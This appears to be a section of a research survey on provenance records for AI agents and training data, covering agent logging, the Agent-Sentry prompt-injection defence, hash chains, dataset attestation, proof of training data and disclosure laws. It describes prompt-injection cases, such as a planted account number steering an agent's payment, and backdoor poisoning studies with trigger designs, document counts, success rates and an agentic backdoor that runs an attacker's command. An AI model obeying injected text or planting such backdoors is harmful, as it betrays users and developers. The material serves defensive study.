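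In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, published PROV, a general model for provenance graphs. It has three basic types of item. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. PROV's agents therefore include people and ordinary software as well as language models that call tools.

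The stored note would have this graph:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising (activity) | used | Web page (entity) |
| Note (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Summarising |
| Note | wasDerivedFrom | Web page |
| Summarising | wasAssociatedWith | Assistant (agent) |
| Web page | wasAttributedTo | Stranger (agent) |
| Payment (activity) | used | Note |

An investigator can follow the relations back from the payment through the note to the web page and the stranger. The investigator can also follow them forward from the web page to find every note and action it may have affected.

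The graph doesn't show whether the note is true. Wang and colleagues add two relations for this, one for evidence that supports other evidence and one for evidence that contradicts it. They also distinguish using data from depending on it, because a step may read ten documents and depend on only one. Finally, they adapt PROV's invalidation relation, which ends an entity's existence, because an investigator needs to mark the false note as unusable while keeping a record of it.

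### How reliable each connection is

Some connections in a graph are much better established than others. Wang and colleagues classify them by how the system obtained them:

- **Instrumented:** the software that runs the agent recorded the connection as it happened. For example, it recorded that the payment step read the note.
- **Inferred:** a person or a model worked it out afterwards, such as by concluding that the payment would have gone elsewhere without the note.
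- **Declared:** the agent reported it, for example by stating that the account number came from the user.

Declared connections are the weakest. A model's explanation of its reasoning is also only a declaration, because the model can cite a document it didn't use or act on a note it never mentions.

More detailed logging can't establish that the payment depended on the note. To test this, an investigator could replay the session without the note and see whether the recipient changes. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers with a limited budget log each step rather than every token, and spend the rest on replay and consistent rules for judging evidence.

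### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover the parts of an AI agent. It adds a type of PROV agent for AI agents and two types of activity, one for running a tool and one for calling a model. Prompts and responses are entities. The graph links each model call to its prompt, response and a description of the model, including its provider and settings. If a tool relied on a model's response, the graph also links the tool's activity to that model call.

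A developer collects these records by adding a short marker to each tool's code and calling the model through a wrapper. The system is open source and builds on Flowcept, a program for recording provenance.

Souza and colleagues designed PROV-AGENT with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. Sensors measure each layer as the printer builds a part, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings, and an AI agent chooses the settings for the next layer. Each choice influences later ones, so a mistake can spread through a print with thousands of layers. If the agent makes a strange choice at layer 2, a scientist can use PROV-AGENT to retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace the inputs back to the sensor data, and find the later layers it affected.

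The preliminary evaluation used a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. Souza and colleagues showed that the graph can answer these questions, but didn't measure how many connections it misses. PROV-AGENT only keeps records, so it wouldn't stop a payment.

### Agent-Sentry

Records of earlier sessions can also help a system judge a new action. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that learns what an agent's legitimate behaviour normally looks like. With each tool call, the agent must state where every argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry checks these declared connections against the text the agent has retrieved. If the agent attributes an account number to the user but the same number appears in an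 untrusted email, Agent-Sentry treats that as a warning sign.

Agent-Sentry builds a provenance graph from these reports and checks each action in up to three stages:

1. A classifier trained on earlier runs compares the order of the calls and the sources of their arguments with known patterns. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. For an unclear call, ordinary code checks sensitive values, such as recipients, against a list from earlier legitimate runs and checks whether their sources are trustworthy.
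3. If the call is still unclear, a language model compares it with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on 5,380 recorded runs from seven simulated agents. It blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs, and only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. A version that used rules instead of a trained classifier in the first stage blocked 95.3% of the attacks but allowed only 89.3% of the legitimate runs. On the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the attacks and allowed about 95% of the legitimate runs.

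These tests replayed fixed recordings, so they show which calls Agent-Sentry would have blocked but not how an agent or attacker would have responded. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, and attacks designed to imitate legitimate patterns might succeed more often.

The plumber's invoice is difficult for this system too. Sequeira and colleagues discuss a user who asks an agent to pay a bill in a file that contains an account number the agent has never seen. The first two stages can't decide, so the language model looks for signs of an injected command, such as an instruction to use a different account. They acknowledge that this won't reliably detect a genuine-looking fake invoice that just contains the attacker's number.

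### Messages between agents

A message from one agent to another can lose its provenance just as a saved note can. If a research agent reads the stranger's page and sends the account number to a payment agent, the payment agent may see only a message from a trusted agent. Limits on delegation don't solve this, because the payment agent already has permission to pay. The software that delivers the message has to attach the labels from the research agent's conversation to the message and apply them to the payment agent's conversation.

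PROV-AGENT can put several agents in the same graph. Wang and colleagues want such graphs to show which agent introduced a claim, which message carried it and which agents checked or reused it. Even with such a graph, deciding which agent was responsible for a mistake requires inference, because a log can show that the research agent sent the number but not that the payment would have been different without its message. AgenTracer, one of the systems in the survey, investigates this by replaying runs and inserting faults.

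When different organisations run the agents, the receiver can't see how the sender assigned its labels, so a dishonest sender could label the stranger's account number as the user's own. The receiver could treat outside messages as untrusted regardless of their labels, but it would then need approval or independent evidence before acting on them.

### Detecting changes to the record

Investigators also need to know whether anyone has altered the record. Wang and colleagues compared tracing systems and found that none of the systems' descriptions mentioned protection against tampering. Without it, whoever operates a system could edit, reorder or delete entries. This matters little to developers debugging their own agents, but it matters to outside auditors.

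One remedy is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and it is impractical to find another text with the same fingerprint. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash. With H for the hash function, a log of the plumber example might contain:

| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the web page | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | Saved a note; source: web page | h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2) |
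| 3 | Refused a payment; source: saved note | h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3) |

If someone changes the source in entry 2 from "web page" to "user", the entry no longer matches h₂. If they also replace h₂ with a new hash, h₃ no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards, so an auditor should keep a copy of h₃ somewhere else. With that copy, the auditor could detect the rewritten log, or the deletion of entry 3.

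A hash chain can't reveal an event that the system never recorded. If the assistant made the payment through a browser that the logger didn't monitor, all three hashes would still be correct. The chain also can't show that an entry was accurate when the system wrote it.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a system that uses a hash chain to record every decision to allow or refuse a tool call, along with the arguments and the reason. Refusals belong in the record because they can influence what an agent does next. For example, an agent whose payment is refused might ask the user for a different account number, and a log of only the allowed calls wouldn't show why.

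Detailed provenance records can expose passwords, private documents and saved notes. Wang and colleagues suggest that protecting a record's structure (its items, connections and order) may be enough. An auditor could then detect deleted or reordered entries without reading the contents.

### How AgentCap records its decisions

A program can also produce an incomplete or inaccurate log by accident. If one part of the code refuses a payment and another writes the log entry, a programmer might forget to call the logging code, or that code might record the wrong agent or reason. AgentCap makes each decision and creates its audit record in the same branch of the code, using the same values for the agent, capability, intent and reason.

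When AgentCap approves a request, it puts the identifier of the decision's log record in the capability token before signing the token. An investigator who has the token can find the decision that authorised it, and nobody can point the token to a different record without invalidating the signature. When AgentCap refuses a request, it issues no token but logs the agent, the requested capability and the exact reason. The log also records delegations and the revocations that follow a fall in an agent's trust score.

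The token's signature protects the record's identifier but not necessarily the record's contents. If someone edited the record but kept its identifier, the signature would still be valid. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't describe a hash chain for the log. Adding one and keeping a copy of the latest hash elsewhere would let an auditor detect the edit.

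## How is the origin of training data recorded and verified?

An agent's log begins when the agent starts running, so it contains nothing about the data used to train its model. Suppose a company trains a model to read invoices, for use in assistants like the one that pays the plumber. A bookkeeping firm supplies about a million real invoices, and the company adds text from the public web. A customer might ask whether the invoices came from that firm, whether anyone has altered them since the firm supplied them, and whether the company trained the model on this data and nothing else. Hashes and signatures can show whether the invoices have been altered and help verify their source. It is much harder to establish that the company used no other data.

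### From collection to trained model

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Several people and programs handle the data before that, and any of them could change it or describe it wrongly. A full record would cover every step:

| Step | Contents of the record | Who signs it | Who may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The source, the collection dates and a hash of each file | The supplier, or the program that downloads the files | The collector, which can add files but not change them |
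| Licence | The licence or contract and the uses it permits | The supplier or rights holder | Nobody |
| Filtering | Hashes of the data before and after, the filter's code and the number of records removed | The filtering program | The filtering program, which creates a new version |
| Mixture | The datasets combined and the share of each | Whoever approves the mixture | The mixing program, which creates a new version |
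| Training run | Hashes of the data, code and starting weights, and the settings | The training system | Nobody may change the data |
| Weights | A hash of each model file and a link to the training record | The developer | The training program, until the developer signs |

The entries for one version of a dataset make up its manifest. Each step creates a new version and leaves the old one unchanged, so an engineer who discovers poisoned data (data planted to make a model misbehave) can find the first version that contained it and every model trained on it.

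*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) also recommends recording how the training run sampled the data, along with its software libraries, hardware type, random seeds, and start and end times. FG-Trac, described in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), provides more detail by tracking how training uses each individual record. In tests on two medical datasets, this tracking did not reduce the models' predictive performance.

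The licence entry is only as reliable as the person who filled it in. The bookkeeping firm might license its collection to the company without having permission from the customers whose invoices it contains. To find out, someone has to trace the data back past the supplier. The Data Provenance Initiative did this kind of work in a large 2023 audit of dataset licensing and attribution. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the audit for its focus on the original sources of training datasets.

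### Proving that a record belongs to a dataset

A hash of the whole dataset would reveal any change to it, but checking that hash requires all the data. A Merkle tree lets someone check a single record with only a few hashes. The method hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. With four invoices:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

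To prove that invoice 3 is in the set, the company supplies the invoice and two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. The customer hashes the invoice to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result matches the root in the signed manifest, the invoice belongs to the set. The customer never sees the other three invoices.

Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for one of about a million (2²⁰) invoices therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with a common hash function that produces 32-byte hashes.

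The proof works only for exact copies. Shen and colleagues point out that a small change to a text gives it a completely different hash even if the meaning is the same. If the company had removed a line break from an invoice, the original would no longer match anything in the tree. A Merkle proof also shows only that a record is present, so failing to supply one doesn't prove the record is absent.

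### Giving a training job access to one version

The company may approve one version of the data and then train on another by mistake. A storage path such as "invoices/latest" can't prevent this, because someone could put different files there after the approval. The root hash identifies one exact version, so the company could build a capability around it:

1. A data manager approves the manifest and signs its root hash.
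2. The storage service gives the training job a capability to read only the version with that root. A macaroon could do this with one caveat that names the version, another that permits only reading, and a third that sets an expiry time.
3. The company's scheduling software starts the job without internet access and without an account that can open other storage.
4. The job recomputes the hashes as it reads and stops if they don't lead to the approved root.
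5. The job saves its results elsewhere, with a separate capability that doesn't let it write to the dataset.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 apply least privilege to training. Existing tools provide some of the parts. For example, LakeFS keeps versions of stored data, much as programmers do with code, and lets a training program refer to a specific version.

Other data could still enter through the training code or the starting weights, which may come from a model someone else trained, so the approval should include hashes of both. The arrangement can stop an honest mistake or a single dishonest employee, but an outside customer still has to trust the company, because it also runs the storage service and the scheduling software.

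### Linking the steps with attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone or something produced a dataset, model or program. To connect the steps, each attestation includes hashes of its inputs and outputs:

| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Raw invoices R₁, filter code | Filtered invoices R₂ |
| Mixing | Filtered invoices R₂, web text R₃ | Training set R₄ |
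| Training | Training set R₄, starting weights, training code | Final weights W |

If someone replaced the filtered invoices before the mixing step, that step's attestation would contain a different hash from R₂ and the chain would break.

Most of the tools come from three open software security projects, in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore. With in-toto, the owner of a pipeline can specify who should carry out each step and in what order. Anyone who later receives the result can check whether this happened (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, *Atlas*, 2025). SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far one can trust the record of how a program was built. The current version, 1.2, released in November 2025, adds protections for how people write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). Sigstore lets people sign files and statements and keeps a public log of signatures. Tan and colleagues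 observe that SLSA and Sigstore largely leave out the history of training data because they were designed for ordinary software.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a specification for signing model files. The signing tool hashes every file and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest, which the developer signs. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025, and a software update, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), followed in October. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

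The manifest's format can include information about datasets, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. But OpenSSF lists training data sources among the details it still plans to add to the signature format. A customer who checks a model's signature today therefore learns who signed the files, but usually learns nothing about the training data.

Signatures also have no effect unless somebody checks them. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that examines every dataset or model before it enters a company's systems, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, so the team can ask for a signature or convert the files to a safer format. Tan and colleagues have not yet published test results for the gate.

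### What a signature proves

If the signing key is safe and the hash function is sound, a valid signature on the invoices proves that nobody has altered them since they were signed. It doesn't show that the invoices were accurate at that time.

A signature is weaker evidence about the source. If the bookkeeping firm signed the invoices and the customer knows the firm's public key, the invoices must have come from someone who holds the matching private key. The firm could still have bought them elsewhere or invented them. If only the company signed, the customer has to trust the company's claim that the firm supplied them. Authors seldom sign their web pages, so a record of a page's origin usually depends on whoever downloaded it.

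*Attestream* (2026) describes a system in which the supplier and recipient of data both sign a record when the supplier prepares and delivers the data, and when the recipient creates or distributes something based on it, such as a model. The supplier sends no further data until the recipient registers a use of the last delivery. This gives the supplier evidence of how the recipient uses the data, but a recipient could presumably register one model and leave another unregistered.

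A signed manifest can't show that a developer used no data beyond what it lists. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, gives the example of a developer that trains a model on its own private collection and then on the trust's data. The developer could sign an accurate manifest of the trust's data and leave out the private collection. Detecting the omission requires examining the training itself.

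### Records from trusted hardware

In their paper on Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues propose to take the record-keeping out of the developer's hands. Atlas runs each step in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose hardware can sign a statement of what software is running there. It works as follows:

1. Before a step starts, Atlas checks the hardware and software, and verifies the attestations for every input.
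2. It hashes the inputs, monitors the step as it runs and hashes the outputs.
3. It signs the record with a key created inside the protected environment. The record includes hashes of the inputs' attestations, which link it to the earlier steps.
4. It adds the record to a public log built as a Merkle tree. The log only accepts additions, so nobody can quietly change an old entry.

A verifier can follow these links from the model back to the first recorded dataset. If the whole training run takes place in this environment, the developer can't leave out a dataset just by writing a false manifest, because the developer doesn't write the record. However, if the developer brought in starting weights from an earlier, unrecorded run, Atlas could identify those weights but not the data used to train them.

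Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype of Atlas by further training two existing models, the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer with it. They describe these tests as preliminary, and both models are small by current standards. Support for attesting GPUs, the chips used to train most large models, was still limited when they wrote. They also assume that the hardware has no known flaws and that the log's operators are honest.

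### Proof of training data

Research on checking the training itself without special hardware largely starts with *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). The paper introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The verifier should almost always accept a truthful account and almost always reject a false one, even from a developer with plenty of time and computing power.

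Their work builds on proof of learning, an earlier method for showing that someone did the computation behind a model. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training, and the verifier repeats some of the training between them. The method only had to stop cheats who wanted to use less computation than the original run. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers showed that it doesn't reliably do even that, because an attacker can forge an acceptable log with less computation than honest training requires.

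In the scheme proposed by Choi and colleagues, the developer gives a verifier a transcript containing the training data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier then combines several checks that need less computing power than repeating the entire training run. A government that repeated the run for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

**The order of the data.** A dishonest developer might search for a different dataset that appears to lead to the same weights, for example by arranging the records in a convenient order. To prevent this, the developer must calculate the random seed from the data itself:

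s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Each d is a record, and r is a short random number that lets the developer do several runs on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which training uses the records. Changing one character in a record produces a completely different order, which wouldn't match the checkpoints.

**Memorisation.** Soon after training on a passage, a model predicts it better than similar text it hasn't seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with:

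M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model with weights W predicts a text. If the developer is telling the truth, M is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then falls. The verifier can test this with just 1% of the data.

In retraining, the verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the results. They won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier has to set a tolerance. Retraining is the most reliable of the checks but also takes the most computation, so the verifier uses it only on suspicious parts of the run.

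Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of deception on a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and divided the run into 18 segments, with a checkpoint after each one:

| Deception | How the checks revealed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jumped suddenly, and later checkpoints showed no memorisation of earlier data |
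| Inventing checkpoints to smooth over such a jump | The invented checkpoints lacked the usual memorisation of the latest data |
| Training on hidden extra data | The weights changed unusually much, and retraining gave a different result |
| Claiming more data than the run used | Too many of the claimed passages showed little memorisation |

The new checks cost about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining.

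### What the checks miss

The memorisation test can't find hidden data, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. That leaves retraining, which helps only if the verifier picks a segment that contains hidden data. If the developer hid extra data in nine of the 18 segments, retraining two at random would include at least one of them about 76% of the time. If the developer hid data in only one segment, the chance would fall to 11%. An unusual change in the weights might show which segment to retrain, but a developer could make the change less noticeable by leaving out as much declared data as it secretly adds.

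Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. The checks therefore can't rule out that the company trained on some copyrighted books, or on a small set of examples that plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input). The researchers also don't claim the method is provably secure.

The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data doesn't exist when the run begins, so the seed can't depend on it. This is a serious gap for agents, since developers often use reinforcement learning to train them. The verifier needs access to the data, code and weights, as well as hardware that can closely reproduce the original training.

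*SciCheck* reduces checkpoint storage by storing a single Merkle root for the checkpoints from each pass through the data and keeping only the parts it later selects for checking. The developer can't replace a checkpoint after learning which parts the verifier will examine, because the replacement wouldn't match the root.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a mathematical statement without revealing the private information behind it. To prove how it trained a model, a company first publishes commitments to its dataset and weights, which, like hashes, fix the contents without disclosing them. The company then proves that running the stated training procedure on the committed dataset produces the committed weights. *ZKBoost* (2026) formally defines the requirements and applies them to XGBoost, a method that builds models from decision trees.

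If a proof covers the whole run from freshly initialised weights, the company can't have added hidden data along the way. Checking the proof requires no retraining, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition model. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. Even if each of those steps took no longer to prove, the whole run would take about 188 days.

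Researchers have tried to make proofs easier to produce by narrowing their scope. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and only methods that adjust a small part of the model. A developer who swapped in an unapproved record or skipped a step could not produce a valid proof. But the proof does not cover the data used to train the existing model.

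Liang and colleagues' system verifies a model's performance without examining its training. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the committed model performs on them. Because the developer commits first, it can't adapt the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof can confirm a claim about a model's performance but not about its training data, because two models trained on quite different data could get the same score.

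Even a proof of the full training run starts from a dataset that the developer chose. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes a related kind of proof, excludes attacks where the developer forges the committed dataset. For example, a developer could train one model on stolen invoices, have it write a million imitations, and train a second model only on those. A proof for the second model would be correct but wouldn't reveal the stolen invoices. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses part of this problem by requiring an outside authority to certify the dataset first, so the result depends on how well that authority checks it.

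ZkAudit, a system covered by the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lets an auditor ask questions about the committed data and receive answers with proofs. For example, an auditor could learn how many of a company's invoices came from a particular supplier without seeing any of them. The answer would still depend on the company having recorded the supplier names correctly.

### Public summaries in the EU and California

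The EU's AI Act requires far less than this. Providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. According to Shen and colleagues, the European Commission issued a standard template for the summary in July 2025, the duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can impose fines from August 2026.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics it must cover, which include:

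- the datasets' sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the number and types of data points, for which ranges are acceptable
- whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information
- when the data was collected and when the developer first used it
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and whether it used synthetic data

Developers don't have to list individual works. An illustrator might learn from a summary which sources a company used and when, but not whether those sources included a particular drawing (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

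The first summaries varied widely. According to Shen and colleagues, OpenAI posted a short, general description. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, and acknowledged that its datasets might include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three summaries was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

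xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued instead, arguing that the law forces it to disclose trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November, and Popular AI reported that it had not ruled by 28 November.

Nobody outside the company can easily check whether a summary is true. Shen and colleagues explain that even general claims, such as whether the data includes personal information, are very hard to verify from the model alone. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any particular agency or provide for audits. The state can sue under its general unfair competition law for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but an honest summary might expose the developer to a much more expensive copyright case. Shen and colleagues warn that some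 developers may therefore find it cheaper not to comply.

A developer could make its summary easier to check by also publishing the root hash of its dataset. The hash would reveal none of the data, but an auditor or court that later gained access to the data could use the hash to confirm that it was the dataset the developer had described. None of AB 2013's twelve topics requires a hash, and a hash couldn't show that the developer had described every dataset it used.

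## What does knowing the origin of training data protect against?

Harmful data can replace a dataset's original content after somebody has listed the dataset, be there from the start, or come from another model and look harmless. A record of origin helps differently in each case, but it can't undo the data's effect on a model already trained on it.

### Web content that changes

Publishers of large image datasets often can't distribute the images because of copyright, privacy or the cost of storage. They publish a list of web addresses and captions instead, and users download the images from the original websites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a dataset can change after its list is published. The captions stay the same, but whoever controls an address can replace the image there. A stranger can gain control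 of an address by buying a domain name that its owner has let expire.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for $60. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, and a model trained on it misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

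A publisher can prevent this substitution by storing a hash of each image with its address, as long as the downloading program discards images that don't match. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets followed their advice on hashes.

The check also rejects a lot of legitimate data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62% of the images that were still available. Many websites had probably just resized their images or saved them in a new format. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of these images, but an attacker can design a harmful image to match it.

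Many datasets use scheduled snapshots of Wikipedia, and a snapshot can include a malicious edit that an editor removes soon afterwards. Checking the snapshot's hash wouldn't reveal the edit, because the edit was already there when the hash was computed. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way if Wikipedia took no other precautions. Delaying the snapshot's publication would help, since editors reverse about half of such edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

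### Harmful content present from the start

Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poisoned text, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that a few hundred poisoned documents could be enough, regardless of how much clean data the model was trained on.

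The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

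Each model continued 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and the test compared the perplexity of the results. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger indicated noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

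Two further experiments had similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They poisoned the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage, so that a trigger would make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They kept all the later training data clean.

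When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, still produced the command after post-training. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, it did so in 50.9% of attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. With the other kind, the figures were 1.8% and 10.5%. But 250 poisoned documents had no effect on any of the models tested, so the earlier result doesn't hold for this attack.

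Two fine-tuning studies also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but their thresholds were far apart. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) tested a trigger that made models agree to harmful requests, and *SilentCall* (2026) tested one that made an agent call a tool secretly:

| Work | Stage poisoned | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned documents or examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
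| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Writing gibberish | 250 worked, 100 did not |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running a command | 250 did not work; 2,500 worked on at most 1.4% of prompts |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning | Agreeing to harmful requests | About 50 |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Calling a tool secretly | None of the attacks worked below 750; many did from about 1,000 |

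In *SilentCall*, the attack failed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. Hu and colleagues' results are less regular. With one kind of trigger, an attack using 50,000 poisoned documents succeeded on 20.8% of prompts for a 1.7-billion-parameter model but on only 0.8% for the largest model, which had trained on more text. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

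The share still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning raised a model's perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the relative increase Δ approximately followed:

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

The values of C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. This result doesn't conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues, because a model can have a backdoor and still perform normally on clean text.

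### Limits on who can contribute

A hash doesn't protect against any of these pretraining attacks, because the poisoned documents are already in the dataset when the publisher computes it.

Filters can remove some of them, but an attacker can compensate by writing more. If each attempt has a probability p of getting a document into the final dataset, an attacker who needs n documents must make about n/p attempts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated p for comments on public web pages. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into stored copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

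p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible for automated software. They posted nothing on real websites, and other developers' filters might remove more.

Websites can make this harder by requiring an account, limiting how often people post and moderating comments. Developers can discard comments or give less weight to pages that anyone can write on, but only if they record who could have written each part of a page. A record that only names the website would give a stranger's comment the same origin as the article above it, just as file-level provenance doesn't distinguish the plumber's account number from the stranger's.

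For the invoice model, the company could accept data only from the bookkeeping firm and allow only a few employees to add files. This would stop strangers from adding data, but a dishonest employee could still plant 250 invoices among a million.

Graf and colleagues also tested how such comments would affect a model by training models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, for example Citroën over Renault. At the highest rate of poisoning, this raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after post-training on clean data. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments the attack grew stronger with model size. Post-training on clean data may therefore remove one kind of poisoning but barely affect another.

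### Harmless-looking data from another model

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can acquire another model's preferences from data that has no apparent connection with them, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describe how the original experiment worked:

1. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982.
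2. They filtered the results to remove any reference to cats.
3. They fine-tuned another model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal. It sometimes answered as the teacher would, with lines such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

The effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also with a smaller open model. It occurred with code and written reasoning as well as numbers, but mainly when the teacher and student started as the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* suggests that the student learns an internal adjustment that reproduces the teacher's bias.

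Later work has found limits to subliminal learning. Experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the effect occurred only with low-rank training, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by learning a small set of adjustments to the weights. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than within the same one.

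In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) dispute that last limit. They report a modified attack that worked regardless of which model produced the data and which model trained on it. It also worked against 11 defences that filter or alter the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that these traits can survive faithful paraphrasing.

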